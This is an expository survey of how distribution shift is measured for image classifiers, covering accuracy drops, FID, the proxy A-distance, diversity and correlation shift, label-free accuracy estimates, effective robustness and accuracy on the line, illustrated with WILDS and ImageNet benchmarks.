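Sketches seem to differ more from ImageNet's photographs than a second set of photographs does, but it is not obvious how to measure the difference. A shift can be considered large because a model loses a lot of accuracy, because the two sets of images look very different, or because the same visual feature goes with different labels. These do not always occur together. Satellite images from a new camera may look different without being harder to classify, while images from two countries may look alike even though metal roofs are a sign of poverty in one and wealth in the other.

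Below, P stands for the distribution of the training data and Q for the distribution of the test data.

### Accuracy drops and the choice of comparison

The simplest measure is the accuracy that a reference model loses. It requires labels for both sets, and both should cover the same classes.

Let A(P→Q) be the accuracy of a model trained on P and tested on Q. The drop is usually measured as A(P→P) − A(P→Q), which Koh and colleagues call the train-to-train comparison. Both terms use the same model but different test data, so the drop may partly reflect harder test data. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart in regions where wheat grows more densely. That alone might lower accuracy on photographs from North America, whether the model was trained in Europe or in North America.

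Adding and subtracting A(Q→Q) separates the two effects:

A(P→P) − A(P→Q) = [A(P→P) − A(Q→Q)] + [A(Q→Q) − A(P→Q)].

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of data when each is tested with a model trained on that kind. The second bracket is the test-to-test comparison. It keeps the test data fixed and changes only the training data, so it measures how much performance the shift itself removes. But it requires as many labelled training examples from the test domains as from the original ones, and Koh and colleagues had too few to use it for any WILDS dataset.

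The substitute is the mixed-to-test comparison, which uses models trained on a mixture of P and Q. For the satellite datasets, these models trained on some later images or on all the countries. The table gives both feasible comparisons for these datasets, with FMoW-WILDS results as percent accuracy and PovertyMap-WILDS results as the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

| Comparison | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | PovertyMap |
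|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | 59.7 − 53.0 = 6.7 | 58.3 − 32.3 = 26.0 | 0.57 − 0.45 = 0.12 |
| Mixed-to-test | 57.4 − 53.0 = 4.4 | 48.6 − 32.3 = 16.3 | 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 |

In the worst region, the 26.0-point gap shrinks by 9.7 points, to 16.3, when the test images are the same. The later images may be less than 9.7 points harder, because only half of the mixed model's training images came from the later period, and a model trained entirely on later images might have done better. Sagawa and colleagues' network, trained with true labels for the extra images, reached 58.7%, about the same as the baseline's 58.3% on the earlier years. That network had a larger training set, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that 16.3 points underestimates the effect of the shift.

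One network can also handle both periods. The mixed model scored 56.9% in the worst region on the earlier images, only 1.4 points below the model trained on those years alone.

For PovertyMap-WILDS, the drop is 0.03 larger when the test data stay fixed. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.06 across the five groups of countries, so it is not evidence that the test countries are easier.

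The ImageNet variants have no training images, so only the train-to-train comparison is possible. Human accuracy is a partial check on difficulty. People's accuracy drops by less than one percentage point on ImageNet-V2, and they classify an estimated 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, so most of these images contain enough information to identify them.

### The reference model

The size of an accuracy drop also depends on the model. Another WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, tests tumour detection in tissue slides from a hospital absent from training. Koh and colleagues' baseline scored 93.2% on the training hospitals and 70.3% on the new one, a drop of 22.9 points. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports 94.7% on the new hospital for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for the same task, so that model's drop was at most 5.3 points. Comparing how well models cope with a given shift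 is a separate problem, for which researchers use effective robustness.

Networks trained in the same way can still differ in accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with identical settings, differing only through the randomness of training. After removing the effect of sampling a finite test set, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the ImageNet validation distribution, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. A group of 50 such networks will typically include two whose true accuracies on sketches differ by more than a point. The reason for the larger spread under shift is unknown, but because of it, a drop measured with one network is less exact than the size of the test set suggests.

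### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Other measures compare the images directly and need no labels. For the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), researchers run both sets through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into a list of 2,048 features. They then compute the average list m for each set and its covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance is

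FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s is the standard deviation. If the feature averages 3 in one set and 5 in the other, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

Hendrycks and colleagues report an FID of 50.40 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set, and about 50.25 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's test set. The FID between the validation and test sets is only about 0.99, as expected from a random split of the same images. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the shift to ImageNet-A is large.

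The filter that selected ImageNet-A's photographs may not account for all of that distance. In a comparison with the full validation set, the different mix of objects would also add to the distance, because ImageNet-A has fewer classes. The FID also tends to be too high for small samples. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and ImageNet-A has only 7,500 images from which to estimate them. A better baseline than 0.99 would be the distance between ImageNet's test set and 7,500 ordinary validation photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes.

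A more basic limit is that the FID doesn't use labels. Shuffling the labels while keeping every image the same would give an FID of zero but sharply lower a classifier's accuracy.

Researchers still use distances related to the FID. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tests a model for tabular data on nine datasets with distribution shift and measures covariate shift with the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance. An optimal transport distance measures how far probability must be moved, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another. The FID is the square of such a distance when both sets of features are normally distributed, and the TabPFN study relies on a similar normal approximation.

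### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A more direct test of whether two sets of images differ is to train a classifier on the question. Researchers mix equal numbers of images from the two sets, train a classifier to predict which set each image came from, and measure its error rate e on held-out images. The proxy A-distance is

d = 2(1 − 2e).

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess (an error rate e of 0.5), 1.6 if e is 0.1, and 2 if the classifier makes no mistakes.

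The idea comes from a theory of domain adaptation that Ben-David and colleagues set out in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). They proved that, for a classifier h,

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½d + λ.

In the theorem, d is an exact distance that the proxy approximates, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the same type can reach on P and Q. If P and Q are hard to tell apart and one classifier can do well on both, a low error on P guarantees a fairly low error on Q.

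A large distance allows a large drop in accuracy but does not imply one. When the classifier separates the sets perfectly, ½d equals 1, so the theorem's upper limit on the error on Q is at least 100%, and any error rate is possible. Suppose every test photograph had a small white logo in one corner. A classifier trained to tell the sets apart would soon learn to look for the logo and reach a distance of 2, while an object classifier that ignored the corner would lose no accuracy.

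A model can also be accurate despite a large shift in real data. Slides from different hospitals differ in staining and scanning, and Camelyon17 has the largest estimated difference in appearance of all the datasets that Ye and colleagues measured. Yet their ordinarily trained network classified about 95% of the slides correctly. A small distance doesn't guarantee high accuracy either, because λ can be large. In the metal-roof example, the images could look the same in two countries while no single model is accurate in both.

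### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues argue that a single number for the distance does not distinguish between two kinds of shift. In diversity shift, the test images have features that never appear in training, such as brush strokes when all the training images are photographs. In correlation shift, the features appear in both sets but go with different labels.

Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, such as the colour of a digit, with density p(z) in training and q(z) in testing. Let S be the features that appear in only one of the two sets, and T those that appear in both. The definitions are

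D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Both range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either set.

Suppose half the digits are red and half are green in both training and testing. In training, 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones belong to class 1. In testing, 10% of red digits and 90% of green ones do. Each colour then contributes 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8 to the integral, so D_cor is ½ × 1.6 = 0.8 and D_div is 0. If all the test digits were blue instead, D_div would be 1 and D_cor would be 0.

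Diversity shift and correlation shift are closely related to the proxy A-distance. For the best possible classifier, half the A-distance equals ½∫|p − q| over all inputs. Diversity shift applies the same formula only to features that one of the sets lacks entirely. Correlation shift also uses labels, which the A-distance does not.

In practice, the density of a feature is unknown and has to be estimated. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which set an image came from, given the image and its label. They take eight features from the network, estimate each set's density in that eight-dimensional space, and compute the integrals by sampling. They balance the classes first, so the method does not measure label shift, such as Africa's different mix of buildings in FMoW-WILDS.

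They tested the estimates on coloured digits, where they controlled the shift. As they made the link between colour and label in the test set more like the one in training, estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0. The earth mover's distance, a general-purpose measure based on optimal transport, fell only from 0.08 to 0.06. When they added blue, estimated diversity shift rose to 0.93. The estimates are less stable on real images. The estimate for Camelyon17 is 1.07 ± 0.80, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

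Ye and colleagues warn that neither number measures how difficult a shift is, and they intend the numbers as a guide to which training methods may help. They compared ERM with 15 other algorithms, and none consistently beat ERM on both kinds of shift. Three of the algorithms do not need several training domains, so they could also be tested on ImageNet-V2, which by Ye and colleagues' estimate has mostly correlation shift. These three had matched or beaten ERM on the datasets with mostly diversity shift, but on ImageNet-V2 they scored 31.9%, 31.0% and 28.3%, against 32.4% for ERM. This only modestly supports using the numbers to choose a method, because the best of the three is within the margin of error of ERM and all four networks performed poorly by ImageNet-V2 standards.

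*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which tests a family of interpretable models under shift, still uses this division and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. The terms do not correspond exactly, however, because whether a shift affects only the inputs or also their relation to the labels depends on which features one looks at. Ye and colleagues assume that the same rule assigns labels to images in both sets, so reversing the colours of the digits completely changes the relation between colour and label but leaves the relation between the whole image and its label unchanged.

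### Splitting an accuracy drop by cause

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the accuracy drop and divide it by cause. Let R_P(x) be a model's average error on inputs like x when the labels follow P, and R_Q(x) the same when the labels follow Q. The two can only be compared on inputs that occur in both sets, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). It is high where both sets have many examples and close to zero where either has few. Writing E_S for an average over S, the rise in error from P to Q is

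(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The three terms add up to the total because the intermediate quantities cancel. The first term is the error due to a larger share of inputs that were already hard in training, the second is the error due to a changed relation between inputs and labels, and the third is the error due to inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Cai and colleagues cannot sample from S directly, so they reweight the training and test examples. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, as for the proxy A-distance. With equal numbers of examples from each set, a training example's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from the test set, and a test example's weight is the probability that it came from the training set. Examples that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct set therefore count the least.

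The first test of the method used census data where the causes of the accuracy drops were known. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia, without information on education, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method correctly attributed most of the drop to a changed relation between inputs and labels, since people with the same recorded characteristics differed in education between the states. A new model trained on the West Virginia data with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland. Another model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, lost 17 percentage points of accuracy, and the method attributed nearly all of that drop to unfamiliar inputs.

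For FMoW-WILDS, Cai and colleagues compared ERM with DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), which also trains on unlabelled images from the test period. DANN learns features that make it hard to tell whether an image came from the training or the test period. Raw images have too many dimensions for Cai and colleagues' own method to work well, so they applied it to the features in each network's second-to-last layer. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost.

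| Cause of the drop | Census, West Virginia to Maryland | FMoW, ERM | FMoW, DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inputs that were already hard | 0.78 | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation between inputs and labels | 6.29 | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Inputs rare or absent in training | 1.35 | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 8.42 | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN made the features from the two periods much more alike, as it was designed to. But it was no more accurate on the later images, because the same features now went with different labels. This explanation follows partly from arithmetic, since if two sets of features have exactly the same distribution, any drop in accuracy must come from a change in how the features relate to the labels. Making the features alike helps only if they still indicate the right label.

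The shift is the same in both FMoW columns, but it looks like a change in the inputs when measured with one network's features and a change in the labels when measured with the other's. The split therefore describes one model under one shift. It also depends on the classifier used to tell the sets apart, which was a simple logistic regression for FMoW-WILDS. If that classifier misses a real difference in the features, the method counts the resulting errors as a change in how the features relate to the labels.

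The method also requires enough overlap between the sets, so it would be unreliable for photographs and line drawings if a classifier could separate them almost perfectly. It works only with average error, so it cannot directly explain the fall in worst-region accuracy on FMoW-WILDS, which is the benchmark's main result. Researchers still use it for average performance, and *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* applies it to tabular data.

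### Estimating the drop without labels

An organisation that maps land use in a new country may have plenty of images but no labels. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on such images from the model's outputs.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), estimates a model's accuracy on new images from its confidence in its answers. Researchers choose a threshold so that the share of labelled ID images with confidence below it equals the model's error rate on those images. The predicted accuracy on new images is the share with confidence above the threshold. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on ID images and 20% of them have confidence below 0.6, which makes 0.6 the threshold. If 35% of the new images fall below 0.6, the method predicts an accuracy of 65%.

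The method predicts accuracy correctly only if confidence and accuracy fall together. It will probably fail on ImageNet-A, because the dataset's filter put no limit on ResNet-50's confidence in a wrong answer. To predict ResNet-50's accuracy of about 2%, the method would need the model's confidence to be below the threshold on about 98% of the photographs.

Another approach is to train two models separately and measure how often they disagree on the new images. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 30% of the images, their average accuracy is at most 85%. The true figure may be much lower, since both can make the same mistake.

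*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate a model's OOD accuracy. It reports that when neural networks' OOD and ID accuracies lie close to a straight line, their OOD and ID agreement tend to follow nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so researchers can fit the line to agreement and use it to convert a model's ID accuracy into an OOD estimate. This pattern has been observed but is not guaranteed to hold in general. On ImageNet-A, where the accuracy trend bends sharply at ResNet-50, a single straight line would give poor estimates.

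*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) compares 150 models on ImageNet's validation set and seven shifted sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. A model gets a high invariance score if it confidently gives the same answer after an image is rotated, and models with higher scores tend to be more accurate. The score helps to rank models on one test set, but it does not directly give the accuracy lost between two sets.

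No method that estimates accuracy without labels can work for every shift. In the metal-roof example, a model's outputs could be the same in both countries while its accuracy differed. Label-free estimates are therefore most plausible when the new images look different but the labelling rule is the same. A model that predicts wealth in a country without surveys is the case where they are least plausible.

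### Opposite rankings of the ImageNet variants

Three of the ImageNet variants have both an accuracy drop and estimates of the shift's size from Ye and colleagues. The drops are for ResNet-50, except on ImageNet-A, which contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. DenseNet-121 is a fairer choice there.

| Benchmark | Accuracy drop on the same classes, in points | Correlation shift | Diversity shift |
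|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | about 90 | 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.00 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.0 | 0.21 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.01 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 12.8 | 0.49 ± 0.10 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

ImageNet-A has the largest accuracy drop, followed by ImageNet-R and then ImageNet-V2. Correlation shift ranks them in the reverse order, and the differences are larger than the error bars. Correcting for the selection bias in ImageNet-V2 would shrink its accuracy drop and sharpen the contrast between the two measures. ImageNet-R has the largest diversity shift, and the other two are nearly tied at close to zero.

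Some of this probably reflects weaknesses in the estimates. ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, which is very few for estimating how a class is spread over eight dimensions, and errors in those estimates could look like a changed relation between features and labels. Running the method on two random samples of ordinary ImageNet photographs with ten images per class, where the true shift is zero, would help check this. The diversity estimates also look inconsistent across datasets, since PACS gets 0.81 and ImageNet-R gets 0.06 for a similar change from photographs to artwork.

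But better estimates would not make the rankings agree, because the measures quantify different properties. Adversarial filtering gave ImageNet-A a very large accuracy drop, regardless of what the photographs looked like. The FID of about 50 and the diversity shift of 0.02 can also both be right, because two sets can have different average features and still overlap almost everywhere. The FID rises whenever the averages move, while diversity shift counts only features that are almost completely missing from one set.

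Saying that one shift is larger than another therefore means little without stating the measure and, for an accuracy drop, the model and the ID comparison. The best measure depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know whether a land-use model will work on next year's images needs that model's accuracy drop, preferably measured with the test images held fixed. If the drop is large, splitting it as Cai and colleagues do helps in deciding whether to reweight the old data, collect images of unfamiliar places or look for better features. A distance between sets of images is most useful as a warning that the data have changed and that someone should label a sample.

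## Effective robustness: accuracy beyond what the ordinary test score predicts

Suppose model A scores 80% on an ordinary test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Taori and colleagues use this example to show why it is hard to say which of two models is more robust. Model B is the better choice if only accuracy on the shifted images matters, but its accuracy drops 14 points from the ordinary test set to the shifted one, while model A's drops only 5.

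Taori and colleagues call model A more robust. But adversarial training also shrank the drop on ImageNet-R while lowering accuracy on both tests, so it is fairer to compare each model's accuracy on the shifted test with that of standard models that have the same ordinary test score.

### Effective and relative robustness

Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues fit a curve β to many models that developers trained without any special robustness method, so that β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary score of x. The effective robustness of f is

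ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

An ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero, however large its drop. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits well, with both accuracies in percent:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

If the shifted test were ImageNet-V2, the line would predict 68.6% for model A and 79.7% for model B. Model A's effective robustness would be 6.4 points and model B's −3.7.

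ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3% on the original images. The line predicts 66.7% on ImageNet-V2, and the network scored 67.0%. Its effective robustness is 0.3 points, well within the margin of error of about 0.9 points. ResNet-152 does better on ImageNet-V2 than ResNet-50, but only by as much as its higher ordinary accuracy predicts.

Relative robustness measures what a particular change to a model achieves. If f′ is the model after the change and f the model before it, then

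τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

The two measures are connected, since the definitions imply that

τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))].

The gain in shifted accuracy is the gain in effective robustness plus the gain predicted by the change in ordinary accuracy. A larger network may improve shifted accuracy (positive τ) without adding effective robustness (ρ), which is useful but is ordinary progress. A change can also raise ρ while making the model less accurate on both tests. Taori and colleagues found this with adversarial training on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which scores a model on its worst frame among similar video frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than ResNet-50 without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a robustness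 method raise both ρ and τ.

### Why the relationship is a line

The formula for ImageNet-V2 can't hold at every accuracy, because it predicts a negative score for models below about 18% on the original images. It also fails for weak models above that level. Recht and colleagues tested a classifier based on Fisher vectors, a method that predates modern neural networks. It scored 35.1% on the original images and 24.1% on ImageNet-V2, where the formula predicts 18.8%. Taken literally, the 5.3-point difference is effective robustness.

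The fit is better on the probit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The probit of an accuracy p is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 99% becomes 2.33. On this scale, a line through just AlexNet and ResNet-152 predicts about 25% for the Fisher vector classifier, within one percentage point of its actual score.

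Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty t and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t), which is 50% when skill equals difficulty. Difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

The classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is the average of Φ(s − t) over the images. If Z is a standard normal variable independent of t, then Φ(s − t) is the probability that Z ≤ s − t, or that Z + t ≤ s. The sum Z + t is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so the accuracy is

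A = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Taking the probit removes the outer Φ and leaves a quantity that rises in a straight line with skill. Now take two test sets with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². Solving the first equation for s and putting the result into the second gives

Φ⁻¹(A₂) = u Φ⁻¹(A₁) + v,

where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). The skill s has dropped out, so every classifier lies on the same line.

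For example, suppose both variances are 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. Then u is 1 and v is −0.35. A classifier that scores 80% on the old test scores about 69% on the new one, and a classifier that scores 60% on the old test scores about 46%. The better classifier loses 11 points and the worse one loses 14, although the new images are harder by the same amount for both. A slope above 1 in ordinary percentages, like the 1.11 for ImageNet-V2, is therefore not evidence that better models have any special robustness.

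Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than the true explanation. Its main assumption is that a single number describes each classifier's skill, so the same images are hard for all classifiers. Effective robustness measures departures from that assumption. A network that is unusually good at drawings for its accuracy on photographs would lie above the line, and describing it would require two skill numbers, one for photographs and one for drawings.

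### Results for 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 78 standard ones, 86 with some robustness method, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet's usual training set. They used the standard models to fit the baseline. On ImageNet-V2, the line fit these models almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). The fit was also close on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95), which shows household objects in varied scenes. On ImageNet-A, the trend bends at ResNet-50, so they had to fit the line in two pieces.

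Hardly any robustness method moved a model off the ImageNet-V2 line. Taori and colleagues also checked whether models with high effective robustness on altered images had it on ImageNet-V2 too. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation (0.24² ≈ 0.06), and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. Both correlations would probably be low in any case, because effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 varies so little between models that much of the variation may be random error.

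Averaging over 38 kinds of corruption could have hidden one that predicts results on natural shifts. Some kinds, such as changes in brightness, did predict these results better than others. But models trained on brightness changes gained no substantial effective robustness on shifts like ImageNet-V2, so the correlation does not give developers a method for improving it.

Training on more data was the main exception, and its benefits were small and uneven:

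| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million images from a Google collection | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million images from the same collection | −0.23 |

EfficientNet-L2's accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. The two models trained on the Google collection differ in architecture and training method, so the table cannot show why only one of them benefited.

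Taori and colleagues then trained models on subsets of ImageNet, with as little as one thirty-second of the images or one eighth of the classes. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the line that predicts accuracy under shift from ordinary test accuracy. More images of the same kind thus seem to raise accuracy without adding effective robustness. Any extra robustness from the larger collections may come from their variety, though Taori and colleagues also suggest that size might matter only above ImageNet's scale.

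### The dispute over data augmentation

Hendrycks and colleagues read an early version of this study as claiming that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts, and they offered ImageNet-R as a counterexample. DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points but barely changed it on ordinary photographs, so by the equation above, nearly all of the gain must be effective robustness.

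Taori and colleagues agree. In the later version of their paper, they report an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for the same combination. They still conclude that robustness methods give little or no benefit on the shifts in their main study, which include ImageNet-V2.

Both findings make sense because this kind of augmentation mainly reduces reliance on texture, and ImageNet-V2's photographs have ordinary textures. Hendrycks and colleagues' own results on DeepFashion Remixed also follow the pattern that Taori and colleagues describe. This dataset contains photographs of clothes in which the size, viewpoint or visible portion of the garment changes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that no method brought a substantial gain there beyond what ordinary performance explained. DeepAugment, for example, raised ResNet-50's average precision from 77.6% to 79.7% on ordinary images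 and from 55.1% to 56.3% on shifted ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right that a method can raise accuracy on a natural shift above what the ordinary test score predicts, but effective robustness on one shift is a weak guide to effective robustness on another. High effective robustness is also a poor reason to choose a model, because a model with less of it can be more accurate on the shifted data. Among models trained without extra data, Taori and colleagues found the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R, 22.7 points, in a network that used a form of adversarial training. The most accurate of these models on ImageNet-R, with 57.8% accuracy, had an effective robustness of only 7.5 points.

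### Accuracy on the line for satellite images

The early evidence for the line came mostly from ImageNet and re-collected versions of standard test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested it much more widely, using over 3,000 trained models. They varied the type of model, the settings, the number of training images and the length of training, and plotted ID against OOD accuracy on the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains.

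| Shift | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS, earlier to later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) to a new collection, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |

On FMoW-WILDS, OOD performance means accuracy in the worst region, which is often far below average. A land-use model's accuracy on earlier images closely predicts its worst-region accuracy on later images, even though the latter is much lower. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better than networks trained from scratch, but both lay on the same line relating the two accuracies, so pretraining improved relative robustness but not effective robustness. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of camera angles helps little with satellite images, which all show the ground from above.

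On iWildCam-WILDS, where a model identifies animals in photographs from new camera traps, ImageNet pretraining did move models to a different line. Angles, lighting and backgrounds vary between cameras, so pretraining on varied photographs may help, but Miller and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference between the two datasets.

They also found shifts with no clear linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44.

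The noise result fits a small theory that Miller and colleagues propose. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, centred at +μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. In the shifted data, the centre becomes αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation γσ, where Δ is a random direction (and β here is a number, not the baseline curve). A linear classifier trained on the original data knows nothing about Δ. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so the movement along Δ barely affects the classifier. What remains is

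Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If the centres move 30% closer together and the spread stays the same, α/γ is 0.7, and a classifier with 90% ID accuracy gets about 82% on the shifted data.

The proof assumes that the clouds keep their shape. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and adding noise of equal strength in every direction changes that pattern. Miller and colleagues therefore tried noise that varies in the same pattern as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Under the theory, pretraining could also lift a model above the line, because other data may contain information about Δ. But the theory covers only linear classifiers on idealised data, and Miller and colleagues do not claim that it explains results on real photographs.

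### Cases where better ordinary accuracy makes things worse

If the line held everywhere, developers could improve OOD accuracy simply by improving ID accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) show in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this approach can fail, and that researchers can miss the failure because of how they choose which models to plot.

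A simplified version of their mathematical example shows how. Suppose a model estimates a quantity y from two measurements. One equals y plus noise with variance 1 in both training and testing. The other equals y plus noise with variance 0.25 in training and 4 in testing. The model gives weight w to the second measurement and 1 − w to the first. If the two noises are independent, its mean squared error is

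(1 − w)² + 0.25w² in training, and (1 − w)² + 4w² in testing.

| Weight w on the second measurement | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Raising w from 0 to 0.2 lowers both the ID and OOD errors. Raising it further to 0.8 continues to lower the ID error but more than triples the OOD error. Choosing the model with the best ID score would therefore select the worst of the four on OOD data. If the variance in testing were only 0.3, the best OOD weight would be 0.77, and lower ID error would go with lower OOD error over almost the whole range.

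Teney and colleagues looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks, which the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose. The ID scores covered only a narrow range, so they also trained sets of 24 final layers with a penalty that pushed the layers to rely on different features. These layers covered a wider range and showed the pattern more clearly. As ID accuracy rose, OOD accuracy rose at first and then fell.

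The decline disappeared when all ten networks were plotted on one graph using only the layers trained for ten passes, because differences between networks hid the trend within each one. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, as in an earlier large study that had reported no trade-offs.

Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird in training but often does not in testing. These are not the datasets with the tightest lines, and Miller and colleagues had already reported Camelyon17 as an exception. The study therefore gives little reason to doubt the line on ImageNet-V2 or FMoW-WILDS, but more reason to avoid choosing models by ID accuracy on a new shift where nobody has checked for a line. Label-free estimates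 that depend on a line, such as the method in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, need the same check.

Wrong labels can also make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data can be enough to cause this when combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label. The paper also proves that a linear classifier's OOD error must be large under certain conditions. A model may use irrelevant details to fit mislabelled examples, and its predictions can then go wrong when those details change. Noise alone is evidently not enough, because ImageNet has many doubtful labels and its models still lie on the ImageNet-V2 line.

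### What a straight line says about the test set

Two studies from 2025 argue that researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from accuracy on the line, the pattern in which better ID accuracy nearly always brings better OOD accuracy. Both concern spurious correlations, which are cues that match the label in the training data but are unreliable elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of training pictures in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model that uses the ground as a cue should fail when cows stand on sand and camels on grass. This pattern of accuracy might therefore suggest that models rarely rely on such cues.

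Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that many benchmarks lack shifts that would penalise such a model. If most cows stand on grass in both the training and test sets, even if fewer do in the test set, using the ground to recognise cows still raises accuracy on both. Models with higher accuracy on one set then tend to have higher accuracy on the other, so their scores form a rising line, and ordinary training (ERM) does best. On this view, IRM and similar algorithms may fail to beat ERM partly because of the choice of test data.

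That criticism is fair for a benchmark meant to test for spurious correlations, but it applies less to WILDS, which uses shifts that arise in practice. If the cues that models rely on do not reverse in land-use images from later years, the rising line is useful information about that application, though it does not show what would happen if the cues did reverse.

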